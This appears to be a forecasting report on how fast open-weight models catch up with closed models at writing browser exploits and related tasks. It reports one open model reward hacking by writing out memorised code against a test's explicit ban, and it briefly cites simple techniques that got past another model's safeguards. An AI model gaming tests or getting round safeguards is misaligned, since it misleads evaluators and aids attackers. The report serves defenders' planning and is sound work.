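AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months is a reasonable value for L, because the closed models AISI used for comparison came out before the April jump. If J is 7 months, the forward lag is 11 to 14 months, and an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. The full interval for J gives a lag of 7 to 20 months.

The calculation is right only if open-weight models stay on their own trend. If the jump came from a training method that others can repeat, an open-weight developer that works out the method will see the same jump in its models, and the delay need not be longer than before.

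Some evidence suggests that training was the cause. Epoch AI distinguishes the Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April from an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the April version was much stronger. A checkpoint is normally the same size as the finished model, so a good part of the lead probably came from late training. OpenAI also got ahead of the trend in April, and GLM-5.3 later more than doubled its predecessor's exploit scores without a new base model.

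Kimi K3 is the best evidence on the other side. Moonshot launched it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Yet in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it wrote no full exploits for ExploitBench's 41 bugs, while the most capable models averaged 20. It reached 32% of the milestones, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a modest gain that one would expect from a developer still on the old trend. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation may explain the weakness.

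A month later, the much smaller GLM-5.3 reached 54% in Z.ai's own tests. So size wasn't the deciding factor, but open-weight developers didn't all get the training right at the same time.

If Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos Preview, the forward lag was under five months, and L + J was far too high an estimate. But GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI in October, which is consistent with L + J so far. For the next jump, L is probably a sensible low estimate of the lag and L + J a sensible high one.

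The jump was also much clearer for writing exploits than for finding bugs. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also searching much harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited networking tool, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the bugs Anthropic showcased. There may be little or no J to add for bug-finding.

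### Open-weight models and biology

AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. A single model can lag by different amounts in different subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

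Published figures for biology are vaguer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, puts closed models "around 4 months" ahead, but doesn't explain the figure or say that it refers to biology. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but graded whether the model answered and in how much detail. A confident wrong answer could score well, so the test doesn't measure how far GLM-5.2 lags behind closed models in biology.

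Scores on SecureBio's question sets allow a rough comparison between open-weight models and GPT-5.5. The American company Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). In April, SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with its biology filters off.

| Test | Human expert reference | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
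|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology laboratory work | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| Rare expert knowledge (World-Class Biology) | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5's molecular biology score about three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. None of the 13 models had matched GPT-5.5 on the other two tests after more than six months, although Reflection did not test Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two groups used different setups, so gaps of a few points may not be real.

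The measured delay also depends on whether refusals count as failures. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 56.2% on the World-Class Biology questions it answered, and no open-weight model in Reflection's tests had matched that score eleven months later. But GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 47%, and Kimi K3 would then have caught up after seven months.

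Reflection's results also suggest that progress on exploits doesn't carry over to biology. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% on the pathogen test and 56.4% on a virology test. GLM-5.3, which shares its base model, scored no more than 60% and 52%. The post-training that produced the leap in exploit-writing evidently didn't raise these scores, so a forecaster who expected biology scores to rise with exploit-writing would have been wrong.

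None of these tests produced a zero. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and eleven solved all ten computer-based DNA design tasks at least once in three attempts. The important unknown in biology is whether a model can help someone with little training do the physical work. Reflection acknowledges that passing its design checks doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory.

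### Why some abilities spread faster

A developer can train quickly on any task that a computer can grade, such as writing an exploit. Reflection's model made over 100 million practice attempts in four weeks, or about 40 per second. A two-week laboratory experiment would produce two results in that time, and a disappointing result might only mean that someone mishandled the cells.

Open-weight models probably do well on exam-style biology questions because the papers and textbooks the questions draw on are mostly available to every developer. Practical laboratory skill is harder to put into a training set, because people often learn it by watching others and never write it down.

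Physical work slows closed developers too, so it doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag. The lag begins only when a closed model has the ability, and the physical work may hold every model back for years. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the distance between computation and laboratory execution a significant constraint. It also predicts that gaps in data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems. A company that pays for thousands of experiments can keep the results private, and an open-weight developer can't recover them from public papers. The lag would then be much longer than the one measured on browser exploits.

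Long autonomous tasks on a computer are easier to grade than laboratory work, but each attempt takes far more computing. Open-weight models have recently made quick progress on them. In AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, matching GPT-5.5's earlier result about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. But Kimi K3 still scored zero on full browser exploits.

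Kimi's success didn't extend to every long attack. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did better than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing, on one suite, but it had no verified solutions on the harder FrontierCyber set. The lag for open-weight models varies across hacking tasks, and they may score zero longest on tests that require both persistence and a difficult technical step.

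### Whether anyone publishes the weights

If a developer builds a model that writes exploits but keeps the weights private, the ability hasn't spread and defenders still have time to prepare. Past lags can't show how often developers will do this, because they cover only models whose weights somebody published.

Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is an early example of an open-weight developer waiting for safety reasons. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. They quote an observer who sees Chinese risk management "becoming more sophisticated". But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

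A two-week wait for a model's weights barely changes a forecast of when open-weight models will catch up, and short waits are not unusual. Moonshot, for example, had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after launching the model as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, require organisations to register to use their strongest exploit-writing models, and have set no date for lifting the requirement. If an open-weight developer restricted its model in the same way, the open-weight score would stay at zero even though that model could write exploits.

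Developers change their policies on releasing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but later kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI, best known for closed models, released the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

Governments could decide whether developers release open weights. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher of US-China technology policy, who thinks China may come to regard models like Mythos as too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. But Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control, The Next Web reports. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for hacking risk and reportedly didn't cover open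 ones. By August the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate those too, according to Axios. Neither government stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Restraint by one developer doesn't achieve much if several have the same ability. If five developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently had a 70% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five would do so is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A government order could bind every developer in one country at once, which would matter most in China because its developers make the leading open-weight models. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, which came out five months earlier. A Chinese ban might therefore add about five months to the delay, although people elsewhere could keep training the Chinese models already published.

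Once one open model with a given ability has been released, the next is also easier to defend, because a developer has little reason to hold back a model that is no more dangerous than one anyone can already download. Reflection judged that Beam would have a "Limited" effect on four kinds of severe risk, including biological weapons and hacking. The biology results behind that judgement compare Beam with twelve other open models.

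### Chips and hidden models

Reflection ran its reinforcement learning on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for four weeks, or about 7 million processor-hours. Its model's scores were still rising with more computing power when the run ended. If exploit-writing also keeps improving with more computing power, developers with the most processors could hold their lead for longer.

An open-weight developer with the tenfold disadvantage in computing power that Ho describes would need 12 months to reach the leaders' current level if its effective computing power grew tenfold a year, or 20 months if it grew fourfold. Most lags measured so far are shorter, so open-weight developers must be making up some of the difference by using published methods, distillation or a narrower range of projects. They might be less able to save computing power on an ability that requires an enormous amount of practice.

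GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on that. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, far less than that of the companies it was trying to catch, yet its models' exploit scores rose steeply within about two months. Investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it may be able to buy much more computing power than its revenue alone would allow, if it can get the chips.

Closed developers also distort the lag when they hold back finished models. Most published lags are measured from a closed model's release, so they will shrink if closed developers start waiting longer to release models, even though open-weight developers are no faster. A forecaster who then applied the shorter lag to a closed model announced as soon as it was ready would predict too early a date for open-weight models to match it.

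Open-weight developers have unannounced models too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that users of the model marketplace OpenRouter were trying a popular anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash. So even if every published open-weight model scores zero, one that its developer is about to publish could succeed.

### Theft as a separate route

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets its full ability at once, without having to reproduce it and without the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests on the developer's service. An intelligence agency that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, which would give one more group the ability but wouldn't create an open-weight model. If the thief posted the weights online, open-weight models would no longer score zero from that day.

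In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The newest closed models are far more valuable than LLaMA was, so their developers have more reason to guard them.

A forecaster has to add the risk of a public leak separately, because the usual lag between closed and open models doesn't account for it. Even a 1% chance of a leak each month would add up to about 11% over a year. That rate is only an illustration, and outsiders have little evidence for estimating the real one.

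## Turning a zero into a dated forecast

A zero gives a forecaster one fact about timing, which is that the wait isn't over. Let L be the forward lag, here the number of months from a closed model's result until an open-weight model matches it, and let t be the months since that result. A zero at time t means that L is greater than t. Let F(x) be the chance, judged before anyone saw the zero, that the lag is at most x months. The chance that an open-weight model catches up within the next s months is then

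(F(t + s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

When t is short, F(t) is close to zero and the formula gives roughly F(t + s), the forecast from before the test. The zero barely changes the forecast because a match that soon was already unlikely. When t is longer than most past lags, F(t) is large and the zero rules out much of the original forecast.

### A fast case and a slow case

Suppose a forecaster considers two cases for the new ability. In the fast case, open-weight developers reproduce it about as quickly as they reproduced earlier ones, with a median lag of 6 months. In the slow case, something delays them and the median lag is 18 months. In both cases the lag follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.4. About two-thirds of fast lags then fall between 4 and 9 months, and about two-thirds of slow lags between 12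 and 27 months. The forecaster initially gives the fast case a 70% probability and the slow case 30%. All these numbers are illustrative.

If S(t) is the chance that a lag is longer than t, the weight on the fast case after a zero at t months is

0.7 × S_fast(t) / (0.7 × S_fast(t) + 0.3 × S_slow(t))

At 1.25 months a zero is nearly certain in both cases, so the weight on the fast case stays at 70%. At six months the probability of a zero is 50% in the fast case and 99.7% in the slow case, so observing one lowers the weight on the fast case to 54%. The table gives the percentiles in months from the closed model's result.

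| Months since the closed result, still zero | Weight on fast case | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| 1.25 | 70% | 3.9 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 54% | 6.6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 27% | 9.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 10% | 13.1 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 6.6 |

In the last column, the expected remaining wait is longer after nine months of zeros than after six, because by then the slow case has become the more likely one. A forecaster who considered only the fast case would instead expect a match within about seven weeks.

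### The forecast available in May 2026

Lee and Brumley published their zeros on 15 May 2026, 38 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap matches the 1.25-month row, so the zeros should not have changed the forecast. The models they tested were older than the paper. According to Epoch AI, GLM 5.1 came out on the day of the announcement and Kimi K2.6 thirteen days later, so neither developer had much time to respond to Mythos Preview. If the count starts in mid-February, when Anthropic may have finished training the model, the zeros still lower the weight on the fast case only to 69%.

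A forecaster in mid-May therefore had to rely on past lags and on judgments about how unusual this advance was. The estimates available by then ranged from about three months (Epoch AI) to about eight (CAISI). Based on these, a median of six months for the fast case is reasonable.

There were also reasons to take a slower catch-up seriously. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* by Forecasting AI Futures estimates from Anthropic's graph that the company's own index of general ability rose by about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A rise of that size had previously taken about six months. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert guessed that leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters and that Mythos might be about twice as big, compared with roughly 1 trillion for the largest open-weight models. He didn't know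 how much specialist knowledge had gone into training Mythos, but he suspected that most of its hacking ability came from being extremely good at coding, which developers can improve with public data.

Lambert estimated that open models usually reproduce a closed lab's ability 6 to 18 months after the lab has it. On 13 April, Fortune (2026) reported a prediction that China would have its own version in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow "within a year or two".

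Counted from 7 April, the two-case forecast gives a 10% chance of a match by early August 2026, a 50% chance by about 20 November, a 59% chance by the end of 2026, and a 90% chance by January 2028. The forecast does not use Epoch AI's June estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in hacking.

A week after the zeros, Cheng and colleagues forecast that Mythos-level models would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. That window runs from 7.5 to 13.5 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The two-case forecast puts only about a quarter of its probability inside the window and half before it. Cheng and colleagues' forecast wasn't specifically about open weights, but a defender who relied on it to guarantee at least six months before such models arrived would have been taking a considerable risk.

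### One exploit or eighteen

Those dates are for a match, which on ExploitBench means 18 full exploits. The first exploit must come on the same day or earlier, so for any date, the chance that an open-weight model has written at least one exploit can't be lower than the chance that one has written 18. Forecasts made separately for the two events can easily break this rule, so they are worth checking against each other.

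It is hard to say how much earlier the first success will come. If the first success takes three-quarters as long as the match, a ratio chosen only for illustration, its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates become early July 2026, late September 2026 and August 2027.

This also means a zero is stronger evidence than a low score. Under the same assumption, no successes at six months means a match will take more than eight months. The weight on the fast case then falls to 36%, compared with 54% if we knew only that nobody had matched the closed model. At five weeks, the difference is still negligible.

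### Other evidence, counted once

Partial-credit results, testing effort, further training, distillation and the subject of the test all affect the forecast date. But a measured lag already reflects much of their effect. Developers were distilling closed models and improving their post-training throughout the period the measurements cover, so a forecaster who starts from a six-month lag and subtracts two months for distillation counts it twice. Forecasters should adjust only for differences between the current case and the cases used to measure the lag.

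| Evidence | What it can change | When to leave the forecast alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | The date of the first success, and the weights on the two cases | Open-weight models are about as far below closed ones as the lag implies |
| Testing effort | How much a late zero counts, and the date of the first success | The tests behind past lags had the same weaknesses |
| Further training | The date of the first success, if outsiders can train a released model | The training is the developer's own work between releases |
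| Distillation | The weight on the slow case, if the useful outputs are out of reach | Developers have their usual access |
| Subject | The median of the fast case | The lag already comes from tests of the same subject |

The simplest way to change the weights is to work with odds. The fast case starts at 7 to 3. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely in the slow case as in the fast one, the odds become 7 to 6 and the fast case's weight falls to 54%. Six months of zeros would have the same effect, so forecasters should be wary of assigning a factor of two to evidence they are unsure about. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would lower the weight to 37%.

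The evidence often isn't independent. In May 2026 a forecaster might have moved towards the slow case because open-weight models built so few engine-level primitives, and again because Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview's exploits. If open-weight models lacked primitives partly because their developers had no good examples of exploits to train on, the two facts share a cause, and multiplying both factors overstates the evidence for the slow case.

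The partial-credit results of that spring probably didn't justify moving the forecast much anyway. Cheng and colleagues observe that Claude models made no progress on primitives inside the V8 sandbox before Opus 4.6, which came out in February. GLM 5.1, released two months later, built a few of them, which is roughly what we would expect if open-weight models lag by several months.

Testing effort works differently, because it changes what the zero itself is worth. Suppose there's a 30% chance that a test misses an open-weight model that could have succeeded with a better harness or more attempts. A zero can then mean either that no such model exists or that the test missed it:

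chance of a zero = S(t) + 0.3 × (1 − S(t))

With this correction, the probability of the fast case after nine months of zeros is 50% instead of 27%. At five weeks the correction makes no difference, because there was almost nothing to miss. But better testing can make the first success come sooner, and in May GPT-5.5's one exploit in OpenAI's own software was a good reason to allow for that.

The lag also depends heavily on the subject, even within hacking. Citizen Hacker, a website that tracked the gap that spring, listed GLM-5.1 at 68.7% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CyberGym only requires a model to trigger a bug. A forecaster who took the lag from it would have concluded that open-weight models had already caught up with every closed model the public could use, though not with Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use and which scored 83.1%. For full exploits,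 a lag measured on long, difficult hacking tasks is a better starting point. That lag already reflects the difficulty of the tasks, so the forecaster shouldn't add another few months because exploits are difficult.

Similarly, a forecaster can use the size of the April jump to justify the slow case or to lengthen the fast one, but using it for both penalises open-weight developers twice.

### Which percentile to plan on

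A defender has to choose a date by which to be ready. Being ready too early wastes money and effort, and being ready too late leaves software exposed. If each month of the first costs c and each month of the second costs e, the expected cost is lowest when the chance that the ability arrives before the chosen date is

c / (c + e)

If a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of unnecessary haste, the right date is the 10th percentile, 3.9 months after the announcement. If the ratio is four to one, it's the 20th percentile, or 4.8 months, and if it's 99 to one, it's the 1st percentile, or 2.5 months. The median is right only for someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, and few people responsible for a browser would think that.

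The defender must then subtract the time the work takes from the forecast date. A browser maker needs to be ready before the first reliable exploit, which in the illustration had a 10% chance of arriving by early July 2026. If finding and fixing the bugs and distributing the patches takes two months, the work had to begin in early May, before Lee and Brumley had published anything.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) predicts that phones, browsers and the big internet services will cope fairly well because they are easy to patch. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems are harder to patch and will cope less well. The two-case forecast gives a 72% chance of a match within twelve months, so a more exact date would help little with equipment that takes a year to patch. Its owners would do better to disconnect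 what they can or put other protections around it.

Someone deciding whether to restrict open-weight releases also needs the late part of the distribution. If a government bans the release of powerful open-weight models from May 2026 because one of them might write exploits, the ban will block only models that can't write them until the month when one that can would have appeared. The average lag in the two-case forecast is 10.4 months, compared with a median of 7.5. The slow case has 30% of the weight but contributes more than half of that average. The ban also has a one-in-ten chance of running for more than 20 months before it blocks a model that can write exploits. A policymaker who looked only at the early percentile would overlook most of that time, although a defender who looked only at the average would start far too late.

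The late tail also depends on whether anyone ever publishes the weights. Suppose there's a 10% chance that nobody does. The 10th percentile hardly moves, from 3.9 months to 4.0, and the median rises to 8.2. But there is no longer a 90th percentile, because the probability that open-weight models have caught up stays below 90% at every date.

### Is the precision false?

One objection is that this method presents guesses as statistics. Researchers have measured only a handful of lags, many of which overlap, and nobody can check whether two is the right number of cases. The objection applies to some forecasts from spring 2026. Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% probability of "full parity before the end of 2026". The site's main projection drew on five or six data points. It also counted any model without restricted access, including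 closed ones, so the 85% figure isn't a forecast for open weights.

Citizen Hacker also measured forward lags directly, on a test of programming skill, and found that they had fallen from 440 days to 106 in about two years. Extending that trend for two more years would give a lag of less than four weeks, but seven thresholds on one test are too few to support that forecast.

The small number of cases is the less serious part of the objection. Suppose the fast case rested on five independent past lags with the same median and spread. Using Student's t distribution instead of the bell curve, to allow for uncertainty in the median and spread, would move the fast case's 10th percentile from 3.6 months to 3.1, a difference of about two weeks. The choice of model matters more, and a forecaster can get a sense of how much by changing one assumption at a time.

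| Assumption changed | 10th percentile | 50th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 7.5 | 21.4 |
| 90% on the fast case | 3.7 | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| 50% on the fast case | 4.3 | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| Log standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases | 3.2 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Fast median of 4 months | 2.6 | 5.0 | 21.4 |

The objection is right about the late tail, which depends heavily on the weights, the least well-supported numbers in the forecast. The 90th percentile is therefore only a rough guess for judging a policy. The early percentile barely depends on the weights and stays between about two and a half and four and a half months throughout. It does depend on the fast median, for which there is real evidence.

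The conclusion about the May zeros is more robust still. Even if the fast case had a median of just two months, five weeks of zeros would lower its weight by three points, from 70% to 67%. Those zeros would be strong evidence only if open-weight developers usually caught up within weeks.

A company that refuses to give a distribution but schedules its patches for next spring has still made a forecast, but one nobody can examine. When the data are weak, it is more sensible to state the forecast in months instead of days, show how it changes with the assumptions, and record it so that people can score it later.

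### What to publish beside a zero

Lee and Brumley's paper sets a good example in many respects. They released the code and test environments, posted the public models' transcripts, and reported partial credit, costs, results under more than one harness, and how consistent repeated runs were. If a model built an engine-level primitive for a bug at least once, it usually did so in 60–80% of its runs on that bug, and Mythos Preview's typical full exploit worked in two runs out of three. At that reliability, three runs would all miss an exploitable bug only about one time in 27. So the zeros are decent evidence that the open-weight models couldn't reliably exploit the bugs in the test, though the test could have missed a success rate of one or two per cent.

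For someone trying to put a date on the first open-weight success, an evaluator should report:

- when each model's weights came out, when the tests ran, and which leading open-weight models were left out;
- when a closed model first reached the level, and whether that date refers to an internal version, access for partners or a public release;
- the number of tasks and attempts, with the upper limit on the success rate for new tasks of the same kind;
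- how far each model got on each task, and how often repeated runs agreed;
- the harness, the budget, the reason each run ended and the number of refusals;
- any further training that the testers tried;
- separate forecasts for the first success and for the match, each with an early, a middle and a late date.

Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint of the closed model, Mythos Preview. A forecaster who confused the two versions would get both the level and the date wrong.

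Lee and Brumley already cover much of this list, but they neither tried further training nor tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that came out three weeks before their paper.

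## What followed the zeros of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo, said defenders had "something like six months before the open-weight models catch up" at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware actor would be able to find bugs and turn them into weapons at very little cost.

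On 22 May, a week after Lee and Brumley published their zeros, Cheng and colleagues forecast that Mythos-level models would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched bugs over the months after April.

### Kimi K3 ends one zero and extends another

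The first big test of these forecasts came on 23 July, when UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, the model wrote no full exploits and reached 32.2% of the milestones. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3's zero was only weak evidence of a long wait, even though it came three and a half months after Mythos Preview and the model was far larger than the open-weight models that had failed in May. In the two-case forecast, the zero lowers the weight on the fast case from 70% to about 63%. Four open-weight models from three developers had now failed on ExploitBench, but by the simple formula, four failures are still consistent with a 53% chance that a fifth model of similar quality will succeed.

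Kimi K3 did finish a different test that no open-weight model had finished before, "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model, open or closed, had finished it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview finished it in three runs out of ten and Kimi K3 in one. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, which would put the first open-weight success 111 days after Mythos Preview's announcement. Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models that UK AISI and CAISI had tested by then, which were finishing six or seven runs out of ten.

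### The first full exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later and released the weights around 28 August, after two weeks of safety evaluation. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and wrote that Mythos-like models "have now arrived".

Three days later, Japan's AI Safety Institute, separate from the British AISI, reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about five weeks. The conclusion may have been correct for the models tested, but it would have badly misled a defender who read it in October as a description of the current risk.

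日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that the institute then tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 bugs, with one run per bug and a limit of 300 turns. At first, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 milestones out of 16, well below its predecessor's 2.80. According to the logs, it had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 bugs, so whatever it had written for them received no credit. The harness had also preserved the model's reasoning in only 6.4% of the exchanges.

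The testers changed three settings together. The harness now sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept newly received reasoning in the context and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then called the grader 181 times, up from 19.

| Model | Average milestones before the change | After the change | Bugs with an engine-level primitive or better | Bugs at the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
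| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.61 | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 2.80 | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | not rerun | 19 | 1 |

GLM-5.3 achieved full code execution on seven of the eight bugs at the top tier. On the other, it took control of what V8 would do next but didn't run its own code.

The testers looked at the logs because the first result was the opposite of what they expected. They could compare it with a predecessor's score and with the average of about 8.7 milestones that Z.ai had published. An evaluator who got a near-zero score for a completely new model might have had no such reason to doubt it, and would have published it.

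Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 blocks a hacking request. On these figures, someone who wanted a V8 exploit in October would therefore have done better with downloaded weights than with Anthropic's public service. The institute estimated that the downloaded model, GLM-5.3, cost about $17 per bug to run, whereas Mythos Preview's original runs had cost about $204 each.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

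GLM-5.3 has probably not caught up with Mythos Preview on full exploits. Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs with three runs at each. Its typical exploit worked in two runs out of three, so a single run at each bug would have produced about 12, compared with GLM-5.3's seven. With only 41 bugs, chance could account for a difference of five, but that would not show the two models are equal.

The two models are much closer on engine-level primitives, one level below full exploits. GLM-5.3 built such a primitive or better on 31 bugs with one run each, and Mythos Preview did so on 35 with three runs each. This helps explain why Anthropic could treat the models as similar even though their counts of full exploits differ. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

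CAISI's result supports the same conclusion. 日本時事新聞 reports it as about 9.8 of 16 milestones, or 61%, counting the best of three runs for each bug. That is 15 percentage points below the average for the leading American models in July.

None of the results for the other candidates shows an open-weight model reaching 18 by early December. Kang and colleagues got five full exploits from MiMo-V2.6-Pro and two from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a better harness and far more turns. AISI didn't test Kimi K3.1 Pro on exploits.

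### Skill or memory?

All 41 bugs in ExploitBench were public before GLM-5.3 came out. As the Japanese institute warned, the model could have seen analyses, patches or exploits for them during training, and a successful run doesn't show whether the model worked out the attack or remembered it.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Irregular's October evaluation, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for a finding the model had already made. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't work on a flaw that was already in the original.

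Using memorised code broke no rules in that test. In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly banned writing out code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, where a model gets the expected answer by breaking a rule on which the test depends. Removing internet access wouldn't prevent this, because the code is in the model's weights. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so memorisation may inflate the scores of both open-weight and closed models.

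Memory is a less convincing explanation for Irregular's other result. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks on CyScenarioBench at least once. This required moving between machines, building alternative connections when a route was blocked, and repairing its own scripts. It was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GPT-5.4 had completed 5 of 11 scenarios in early March, just under six months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The set of scenarios has since changed, so that interval is only a rough guide to the lag.

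The best evidence of real skill is Epoch AI's report on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet shipped them to users, so the model is much less likely to have memorised exploits for these bugs than for those in a public benchmark. The exploits also target a real browser, whereas ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without a browser's other protections.

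It also makes Chmura's forecast more plausible, because attackers can use a published fix to find the bug while users are still exposed. But a researcher's working exploit doesn't show that attackers have started doing this more often.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Like the developer of GLM-5.3, Moonshot had improved its model considerably without a new base model.

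*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AISI compared the two models on three new simulated networks. The first, Doing Life, is a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three runs out of ten and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 finished two and reached step 19.

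In the advanced version, the model starts outside, with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack. Kimi finished one run in ten and Mythos 5, the closed model, finished none, although it once reached step 21. Their average performance was similar. One success in ten runs is almost the same result as none, so the zero does not show that Mythos 5 is months behind, and zeros in general need the same caution.

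Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, and Kimi ran as Moonshot had released it. Kimi never refused, and each of its successful runs cost about $42. Any steps Moonshot took to reduce Kimi's hacking ability didn't stop it from performing like the best closed model of June.

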